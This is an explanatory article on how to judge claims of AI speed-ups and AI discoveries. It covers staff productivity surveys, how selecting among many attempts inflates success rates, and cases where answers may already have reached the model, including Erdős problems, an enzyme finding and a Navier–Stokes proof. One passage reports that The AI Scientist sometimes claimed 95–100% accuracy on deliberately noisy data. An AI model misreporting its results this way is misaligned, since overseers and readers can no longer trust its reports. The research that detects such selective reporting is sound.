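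- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output is, after they have changed their mix of tasks.

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so output rises to four documents and eight pull requests.

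The old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50% (12/8). If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, an uplift of 41%, between the other two.

The gap between measures of uplift widens when AI helps a lot with some tasks. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that people do only because AI has made it quick. An example might be building an elaborate dashboard for data that somebody could have read in a table.

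The value is certain to lie between the other two only if people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI helps with each. The developers in METR's trial were off by nearly 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI helped, so in practice the value could fall outside that range.

This also makes it harder to tell how the tasks that developers withheld from METR's second trial affected its result. If a developer would have spent 20 hours doing a task by hand that takes 2 hours with AI, leaving it out makes the measured time saving too small. If the developer would never have done the task by hand, AI didn't save them 18 hours. So the people who run a trial should ask whether a participant would do the task without AI, as well as how long it would take.

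### What staff believe about their own speed

Most figures for AI companies come from staff surveys. According to a METR survey report (2026), Anthropic published surveys of fewer than 20 people alongside Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then polled 130 people on Slack for Mythos Preview. The median answer in that poll was the fourfold figure mentioned earlier.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company knows what the question was, and that different questions have very different answers. It lists four possible meanings of "uplift":

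- Serial labour acceleration is how much faster all staff would have to work at everything, without AI, for the company to be equally well off.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff the company would need, all without AI.
- Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The last is the share of work done by AI, such as the share of lines of code.

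Under the first meaning, fourfold uplift would be as good as having every employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thinks this is very unlikely. Its best guess is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and it believes that well-informed Anthropic staff would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4. (Faster research staff would still not mean equally faster research, which also depends on computing power.)

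The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Somebody who answers "4" may well be thinking of their current work, which includes tasks they took on because of AI. METR's survey report gives an example. If a person spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed the rest of the time, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. That person could truthfully report nearly fourfold uplift even though the only thing AI helped them produce was a small website.

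Redwood Research's 1.55 is a guess, which Redwood describes as low in confidence and precision and does not support with data from inside Anthropic. Redwood makes a strong case against taking the 4 literally but a weak one for 1.55 in particular.

METR tried to get better answers by asking about value as well as speed in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work was, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect speed to rise more than value if people were taking on quicker, less valuable tasks.

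Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views on AI.

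The error measured in the 2025 trial isn't a reliable correction for the surveys. Developers in that trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were really 0.84 times as fast, and shrinking Anthropic's survey figure of 4 by the same proportion gives about 2.7. But METR knows of no other study that compares people's beliefs with measured results for the same work, and there's no reason to expect that 16 developers using early-2025 tools made the same size of error as Anthropic's staff did a year later.

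Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that research output depends equally on code and everything else:

output = code^0.5 × everything else^0.5

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. This estimate barely changes under different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, but it is much more sensitive to whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the midpoint of that range, about 1.8 times, the eightfold rise in lines is only a 4.4-fold rise in useful code. A version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant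 code the most then gives an uplift of about two. Kwa settles on around 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason to lower the estimate. Under Kwa's formula, the 17-fold rise in lines of code they found would mean a fourfold rise in output, but releases rose by only 30%. This doesn't refute Kwa's estimate, because they studied GitHub developers rather than Anthropic researchers, and releases don't measure research. But it suggests that lines of code can grow far more than the output people care about.

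METR's survey asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was worth 29% of their estimated salary. METR would like to ask again and then take AI away for a month from some respondents chosen at random, which could turn the next survey into a trial. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, and the output of those who lost AI could be compared with that of colleagues who kept it. However, an AI company might not agree to take its own tools away from its researchers.

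## Counting discarded attempts and human selection

A randomised trial counts every task, including those that went badly. Announcements of AI discoveries usually describe only a success, so a reader can't tell whether it was the AI's first attempt or the best of a thousand. The log of the successful attempt doesn't show how many others there were or who chose it.

### What many attempts and one choice can do

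The earlier example of 300 attempts at a proof relied on a formula that works for any number of attempts. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A system with a 2% success rate has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A published success is therefore weak evidence about the success rate unless the number of attempts is also reported.

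A person who picks one of N outputs adds at most log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For one of 40 outputs, the maximum is 5.3 bits. The person adds less when the choice is obvious. If 39 of the 40 attempts crashed, anybody would pick the remaining one, so picking it adds almost nothing.

Choosing among N attempts can multiply the success rate by up to N. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who can reliably spot a success among 40 attempts raises the rate to 55%, though choosing one of 40 conveys only about five bits. Spotting the success may also take an expert several days, which the bit count doesn't measure.

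The third formula is for failures. If n reruns all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose the agent in the invented project fails ten times in a row without the third hint. Its success rate could still be as high as 26%, so the researchers couldn't yet claim that it needed the hint. A hundred failures in a row would lower that limit to 3%.

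### Who chooses, and between what

A person who reads the outputs and keeps the best one contributes judgement after seeing what the AI can do. If a test fixed in advance selects the output, people contributed the test but made no further judgement. In the invented project, such a test selected attempt 40, the first to meet the target score.

A fixed test can still favour lucky attempts. If none of the 40 methods saves any computing, but random variation typically moves each measured saving by about 3 percentage points, the best of the 40 will appear to save about 6.5%. Rerunning the best method, as the researchers did during their two-day check, shows whether its saving was luck.

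An AI can also make the selection, as in The AI Scientist, where a language model picks the most promising experiment at the end of each experimental stage and drops the others. The dropped experiments then add to the cost but not to the human contribution. The AI's selection can go wrong. According to Undark, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues gave a later version of The AI Scientist a task with deliberately noisy data, and it sometimes reported 95% or 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. His team wrote an algorithm that flags cherry-picked datasets and selective reporting of positive results.

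It also matters whether somebody chose among attempts or among problems. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of solving any problem, while another always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the rest. If each tries 50 problems once, each will solve about one. When rerun on the problem it solved, the first agent will usually fail, showing that it was lucky, but the second will succeed every time. Reruns can therefore reveal hidden selection of attempts but not hidden selection of problems.

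Knowing which problem to try is valuable in itself. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes the claim that two models already available to the public could prove one of these results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat. The post describes the ten as the successes from "a bunch of open math problems". People who tried other models on the ten problems could know beforehand that an AI had solved them, but OpenAI didn't know which problems its model could solve when it started.

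### From 161 ideas to three submissions

Yamada and colleagues published unusually full figures for the papers that The AI Scientist wrote for a conference workshop:

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Label noise calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 3 |

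People filtered the work in three steps. They first checked whether an idea suited the workshop and was realistic for an AI system. They then rejected experiments whose code failed or didn't test the idea. Finally, they looked through the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and excess length. For the pest detection paper they also chose several real-world datasets, rewrote the prompt to emphasise practical fields such as agriculture, and picked the one idea out of 136 that suited the pest data.

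The one paper that passed review was about compositional regularisation, a way of encouraging a neural network to combine things it has learned. Its three reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. The team withdrew the paper, as it had agreed in advance to do. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

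Choosing that paper meant picking one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experiments and one of 24 drafts, which amounts to at most 12.2 bits of information. Most of the selection criteria were routine, and a program could probably have applied some of them. The chosen paper still had a serious fault, because about 57% of its test data also appeared in its training data.

One of the three submitted papers succeeded, but nobody knows how many of the 37 drafts would have. If the other 34 would all have failed, the success rate would be about 3%. That is probably too low, because many of the drafts described the same experiment and might have received similar reviews.

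The contribution statement discloses that three authors "read and validated the work of many AI-generated papers to select submissions", but it doesn't give the time they spent.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on all 700 problems marked open in December 2025. The agent checked its own answers first, and people graded those that passed.

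| What remained | Number | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's website |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | The AI's own checker |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | Mathematicians |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | Mathematicians |

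A press release could truthfully have reported a success rate of 31.5% (63 of 200) or 0.7% (5 of 700). Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, and many of those were trivial. Of the remaining 13, eight matched solutions that already existed, leaving five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 of 700 as a proof-success rate because the 13 include both new proofs and answers found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

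Feng and colleagues call the five solutions autonomous, and the AI did find the arguments without help. But without the mathematicians, Google DeepMind would have had 212 answers, most of them wrong, and no way to tell which five mattered. Selecting them took far more judgement than selecting results in the workshop experiment, because it depended on what Erdős had meant and what other mathematicians had already proved. The experts thought that none of the five deserved a research paper on its own.

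The AI's checker also selected among the answers. Nobody graded the 488 it rejected, so some of them may be correct.

Feng and colleagues published the whole sequence on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that people who argue that AI is speeding up science often cite only its successes and leave out the time spent on wrong answers and on searching the literature for earlier solutions.

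### Two solutions or five

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) controlled the conditions more closely in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, picking the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Adamczewski's organisation, Epoch AI, then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. An attempt counted only if Lean accepted the proof or disproof.

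A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Over all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
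| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The cost of a solution depends on which attempts one counts. The cheapest solution to problem 74 cost $47. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems.

The table also shows that the formula for N attempts can give the wrong answer when the chance of success varies between problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, about three attempts per problem would have solved around 12 of the 61 problems in the table. Astra solved only five, because it solved two of them every time and most of the others never. More attempts help with problems like 548, which Astra can solve some of the time, but not with problems it can't solve at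 all.

It is hard to tell which of the 56 unsolved problems are beyond Astra. Three failures on a problem are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%, and Problem 548 would have looked the same as these if its one successful attempt had failed. The 172 failures together limit Astra's average success rate on those attempts to about 1.7%, so few of the 56 can be as easy for Astra as Problem 548.

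### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a public challenge to test whether AI can answer research questions "without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026). They chose ten questions from their own research whose proofs they hadn't published, posted the answers in encrypted form, and gave everyone a week to answer. Scientific American reported that the rules barred human mathematical input, but the organisers didn't enforce any rules or grade the answers, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

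In the organisers' own tests, the best public models proved two of the ten statements, and outside groups proved one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests the companies may have used better, unreleased models. Making more attempts and having better-qualified people choose among them would also have helped.

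OpenAI was fairly open about its part. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says that it ran an unreleased model with "limited human supervision", which included several kinds of human input:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
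- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement.

The first item is steering, and the last is selection. Selecting from even "a few" attempts could make a big difference. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a perfect judge choosing from four independent attempts will find a correct proof 76% of the time. OpenAI's judges weren't perfect. They first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct and later accepted that it was wrong. OpenAI believed at least five of its ten proofs were likely correct.

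The model also changed during the week because OpenAI was still training it. It solved problems 9 and 10 early and problems 6 and 4 later, so some of the retries went to a better model. The post doesn't include the number of attempts each problem took. OpenAI later added examples of prompts meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model, but reconstructed prompts are weaker evidence than the original log.

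OpenAI published answers to all ten problems, including the ones it had little confidence in. It therefore selected among attempts but not among problems, so readers could compare its successes with the full list. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* was harsher, describing the effort as involving "rule-breaking human prompting".

### Signs of hidden selection

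Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) puts the claim that AI can do research mathematics in a deliberately vague form: some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", and with some success rate. Anyone who announces a result should be able to replace each "some" with a figure or a description. Several features of a published claim suggest that selection has been left out:

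- It gives the number of problems the AI solved but not the number it tried.
- It uses phrases such as "best of a few" or "the most promising outputs" without giving a number.
- It gives the cost of the successful run only.
- The list of problems first appeared together with the solutions.
- The model, prompt or budget differs from problem to problem, perhaps because people kept changing things until something worked.
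- The contribution statement credits people with reading outputs or choosing submissions, but the main text calls the work autonomous.
- The result only just beats the standard method, and nobody has rerun it.
- Other people can't reproduce it with the same model and prompt. After 20 failed reruns, the success rate is probably below 14%.

None of these signs proves that anybody hid anything, since people often leave out failures because they didn't think to count them. The first is probably the most common in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and add that companies frequently don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing they used.

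### Four remedies

The first remedy is to publish the list of problems before running the AI. Bloom's list of 68 problems works this way even for results from companies that don't report their failures. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release of AI-generated manuscripts. This count combines everyone's work, so it isn't a success rate for any model, but nobody can improve it by dropping unsolved problems from the list.

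A company that writes its own list could run the AI privately first and register only the problems it solved. A list is therefore safer if it comes from somebody who hasn't seen the outputs, or from an existing collection used in full. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a team that ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean library. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

The second remedy is to fix the budget, including the number of attempts. On another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). Keeping to a budget can exclude a solution. Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, in the official run, but Epoch AI had calculated the spending at another model's prices. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405, so Epoch AI left it out of the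 score and reported it with the extra attempts.

Reporting every attempt takes the least effort of any remedy but is the hardest for outsiders to enforce. A useful record would give the date, problem, model version, prompt, cost and outcome of each attempt, and who or what chose the winning one. For the invented project, it would list the 39 attempts that fell short and the earlier run that the researchers abandoned. Combining attempts without saying so can change even a simple score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard problems in each of two runs, but eight in total because the two sets of six differed.

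The fourth remedy is to have somebody else run the AI. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers of the second First Proof batch ran every query themselves. They tested four systems on ten new problems, and thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of nine problems with one query each, at about $12 a problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that solved six of the ten at about $350 each. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, so picking the best of the four systems' answers to each problem would have produced a higher score than any one system achieved.

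Independent testing also has limits. The First Proof organisers tested only publicly available models, which left out the companies' strongest unreleased systems. The mathematician Lauren Williams told Scientific American that the organisers considered this the right choice for a public service. Epoch AI, however, was able to check a success from outside the organisation, in which Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the solution could be reproduced in its own setup, and that three other models or versions could also solve the problem at least some of the time.

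### Human scientists discard ideas too

It may seem unfair to expect AI developers to publish their failed ideas, since human scientists rarely do. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says that its system needed about ten ideas to find one that worked, after people had filtered some out, and notes in passing that human scientists' ideas don't always work either. The report also cites another system that generated about 5,000 ideas, 21 of which led to genuine innovations.

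The objection is right that failed attempts don't change whether a result is true. A proof that Lean accepts is correct no matter how many failed attempts came before it. The objection is also right that comparisons should be fair. Comparing Google DeepMind's 0.7% with mathematicians' published papers would be misleading, because the papers leave out the problems those mathematicians failed to solve.

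For attribution, though, it matters who discarded the failed attempts. A mathematician who has ten ideas and drops nine both invented and chose the one that worked, so the nine failures don't change who deserves the credit. If an AI has the ten ideas and a mathematician picks the good one, the mathematician did part of the work. An AI's failures are therefore comparable to a human scientist's only when the AI discards them itself, and even then they count toward the cost of the result.

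A company can also run thousands of attempts in a week, while a mathematician can work seriously on only so many problems in a career. Colleagues have a rough idea of how long a mathematician spent on a problem, but outsiders have no way to guess how many attempts a company made. A 2% success rate is a poor prospect for a person who needs a month per attempt, but workable for a company that can run 50 attempts overnight.

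Human practice in reporting failed attempts isn't a good standard for empirical research. If 20 teams test a useless drug and only the team with a lucky result publishes, readers will be misled even if no AI was involved. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason.

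## Checking whether the answer was already in the AI's inputs

An AI can solve a problem on its first attempt, without hints, because someone else had already solved it. Contamination means that the answer, or a key part of it, reached the AI through training data, search or the prompt. Suppose the winning combination in the invented project appears in a little-read workshop paper from three years earlier. The saving is still real, but neither the agent nor the researchers discovered the method, and the argument over the third hint matters much less.

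Contamination comes in degrees. The AI may have had the whole answer or only the key idea. Even a rumour that somebody has solved the problem helps, because whoever runs the AI then knows that it is probably worth using a lot of computing power on it.

### How earlier work gets in, and how to find it

| How it gets in | What to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the result was public before the model's training data ended | Sources nobody has found, and text that was never public |
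| Web search | The log of every query and every page the agent opened | Ideas the model already had from training |
| The prompt | The full text, including examples and attached files | Why people chose those examples |
| Shared drafts | The author's account settings and the developer's training records | Almost everything, for outsiders, who can't see the records |

A literature search by specialists helps with all four, because specialists know the other names an idea has had. Feng and colleagues needed such a search to exclude the Erdős answers that their agent had rediscovered. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the answer, since answers may be in old theses, patents or papers in another field.

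A model's training cut-off is the date of the newest text it learned from. If a result first became public after that date, the model can't have learned it from public text. Developers often continue training a model on newer material, though, so the date has to include that later training.

If the search log shows that an agent opened the crucial paper before proposing the idea, the agent may have taken the idea from it. If the agent opened the paper afterwards, it was probably checking whether the idea was new.

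Unpublished problems, like those the First Proof organisers used, once ruled out nearly all contamination, but they are less reliable now that researchers write their drafts with chatbots. OpenAI trains its models on conversations from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user switches this off, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Business accounts and API access are exempt by default. An author who wants a clean test problem therefore has to keep it, from the first draft, out of any account with training switched on.

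### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed.

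Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, accepted that the model had found only existing solutions, but argued that finding them was still valuable. He had a point, because a mathematician could otherwise have spent months on a problem solved decades ago. But credit for the solutions belonged to the people who wrote the papers, and the AI's contribution was finding those papers.

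Contamination is almost too strong a word here, since the model was searching the literature and found existing papers. People introduced the error when they summarised the work. Anyone who had opened the papers or asked Bloom what "open" meant would have caught it in minutes.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The answer was harder to trace in a case from February 2025. Google had built an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question that his team had answered but not published. The team had studied stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria by packaging themselves like viruses, and wanted to know how the same ones came to be in many different species. They concluded that the stretches pick up tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.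 The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so a new tail lets the DNA enter new hosts.

After two days the co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first in a list of five. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

Critics then pointed to published clues, including a 2023 paper in which Penadés and his colleagues reported that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. New Scientist reported that the system had received this paper. Penadés said that all the pieces of the hypothesis had been published separately and that the system had put them together. So most parts of the hypothesis had already been published, though the hypothesis itself had not.

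The group had those parts too but did not combine them quickly. It had assumed the DNA could take tails only from phages in the same cell, which made the right answer look impossible. The system may have succeeded partly because it ignored that assumption.

Headlines compared the system's two days with the group's decade of work, but the decade included experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. The system also started from a question written by people who knew the answer, and they can leave out dead ends without meaning to.

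### An enzyme system in the DNA of viruses

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its AI had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as odd repeats in bacterial DNA, so repeats next to an unfamiliar enzyme attract attention.

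The work had five steps:

1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, and gave them five examples.
2. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, wrote their own search software and examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes.
3. The agents picked out about 3,500 candidates and cut these to 20.
4. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside one enzyme's gene, flagged a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for human review.
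5. People did the laboratory work. They put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them.

The finding was a system made up of an enzyme gene, a partner gene and a long row of repeats in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Nobody knows what the system does. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses the RNA.

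The cut from 3,500 candidates to 20 counts towards Claude's part, because the agents made it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude recognised the repeats directly from the DNA in Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent could see the pattern in its input, but it does not rule out that Claude had learned in training that such a pattern beside such an enzyme was worth reporting.

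Ten further runs did not find the array. If they repeated the same search, the earlier formula for failed reruns implies that the success rate is probably below 26%, so the discovery was partly luck. The failures are also weak evidence against contamination, because a model that had memorised the system would probably have found it more often.

If one of the five examples came from a jumbo phage, the scientists had pointed the agents towards the right place, but if all five came from ordinary bacteria, the agents got further on their own. The exact prompts would help to settle this, but the New York Times reporter Carl Zimmer notes that the scientists did not describe them.

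The people who wrote the prompts were also experts. The molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein counted four senior molecular biologists among the report's six authors, according to CNN reporting carried by Scripps News. The lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. This doesn't show that they steered the agents towards the repeats, but they knew which kind of enzyme was likely to have interesting neighbours.

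### The researcher who had shared his drafts

Days after the announcement, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and his group at the University of Copenhagen had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons.

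Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Zimmer's newspaper reviewed messages, figures and records of conversations, which seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others in the field had known about the systems for years. Mestre's claim to have found them first is therefore fairly strong, but that doesn't establish whether Claude learned of them from him. If it didn't, Claude rediscovered something a few specialists already knew, which makes the result less new but Claude's contribution no smaller.

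Mestre told CNN that he sees two explanations. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or, as he finds more plausible, the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's denial addresses only the first. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work and says he can't demonstrate that it did.

Claude could also have learned of earlier work from public sources rather than private conversations. A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described one of the enzymes in a jumbo phage and a non-coding region next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre advised, filed a patent application in 2023 covering the enzymes he had found. Patent applications usually become public after about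 18 months, so it may have been available too. Anthropic says Claude's key contribution was identifying the repeats and the partner protein, which go beyond the enzyme itself. Mestre says his group had identified both over a year earlier.

He was also struck by an overlap in method. Anthropic's scientists said Claude had independently retrieved data from other researchers' 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by jumbo phages. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared the unpublished results with Claude.

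How much this overlap matters depends on how likely it was without any copying. Suppose that copying would have made it certain. The overlap then multiplies the odds of copying by

1 / (chance that an independent team would use the same data)

The odds rise by a factor of only 1.1 if nine in ten independent teams would have used that experiment because few others exist, but by a factor of 10 if one in ten would have. A specialist could estimate the share of teams that would have chosen it by listing the public datasets that would have worked. Mestre acknowledges that "coincidences happen" and that people in the field do similar things.

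Two experiments could narrow the question further. Researchers could ask the model, without web access, about details that appear only in Mestre's drafts. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the drafts, but a wrong one would prove little, because models can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Researchers could also invent a genome and hide in it a made-up array of repeats beside a made-up enzyme. If agents flag this array about as often as they flag the real one, they don't need to remember jumbotrons to find this kind of arrangement.

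An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's training records could check the denial directly, but none has yet. Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in the answer, though its denial is specific and outsiders have no evidence that contradicts it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have tried for about 90 years to find out whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give an infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

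On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, by an internal system, that blow-up can happen. Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic but was collaborating in a personal capacity. They had proved blow-up with an outside force for three simpler sets of equations. Buckmaster also published a statement questioning how OpenAI had come to work on the problem. The dates come mostly from Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*:

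| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge reach their central results after about a year's work, using models from several companies |
| 22 August | They finish checking the results by machine |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the model it will use |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets the model on all the open ones |
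| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about his results |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a proof after about 88 hours |
| 8 September | Both sides publish |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

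The drafts were older than the model, so the training dates can't rule out contamination. OpenAI then said publicly that it had not consulted the pair's data. According to The Insider's *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»*, it added that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Removing names from a mathematical draft leaves the mathematics intact, so de-identification would not prevent contamination.

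OpenAI later went further and said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a BBC report. If those two months ran up to September, they include the August breakthrough but not the project's first ten months, when the pair may have chosen their approach.

Buckmaster is suspicious mainly because of that approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the idea of using a carefully shaped outside force, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knows was pursuing it. He doubts anyone would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But the official statement explicitly allows a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, so a model could have combined the two without seeing any private draft.

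OpenAI's agents also proved blow-up without an outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. That is stronger than the pair's own Euler result, so the agents can't simply have copied it. They could still have got the idea of where to start from a draft.

OpenAI says the rumour prompted its effort. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement. On the same call, he learned that a team had worked on the problem, that the agents had started on easier problems and that another OpenAI model had written the prompt he had seen. OpenAI's published post describes this process in detail. Choosing the easier problems is a form of human input, and it could have pointed the agents to the right approach without any contamination. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, and publishing them would let everyone else check.

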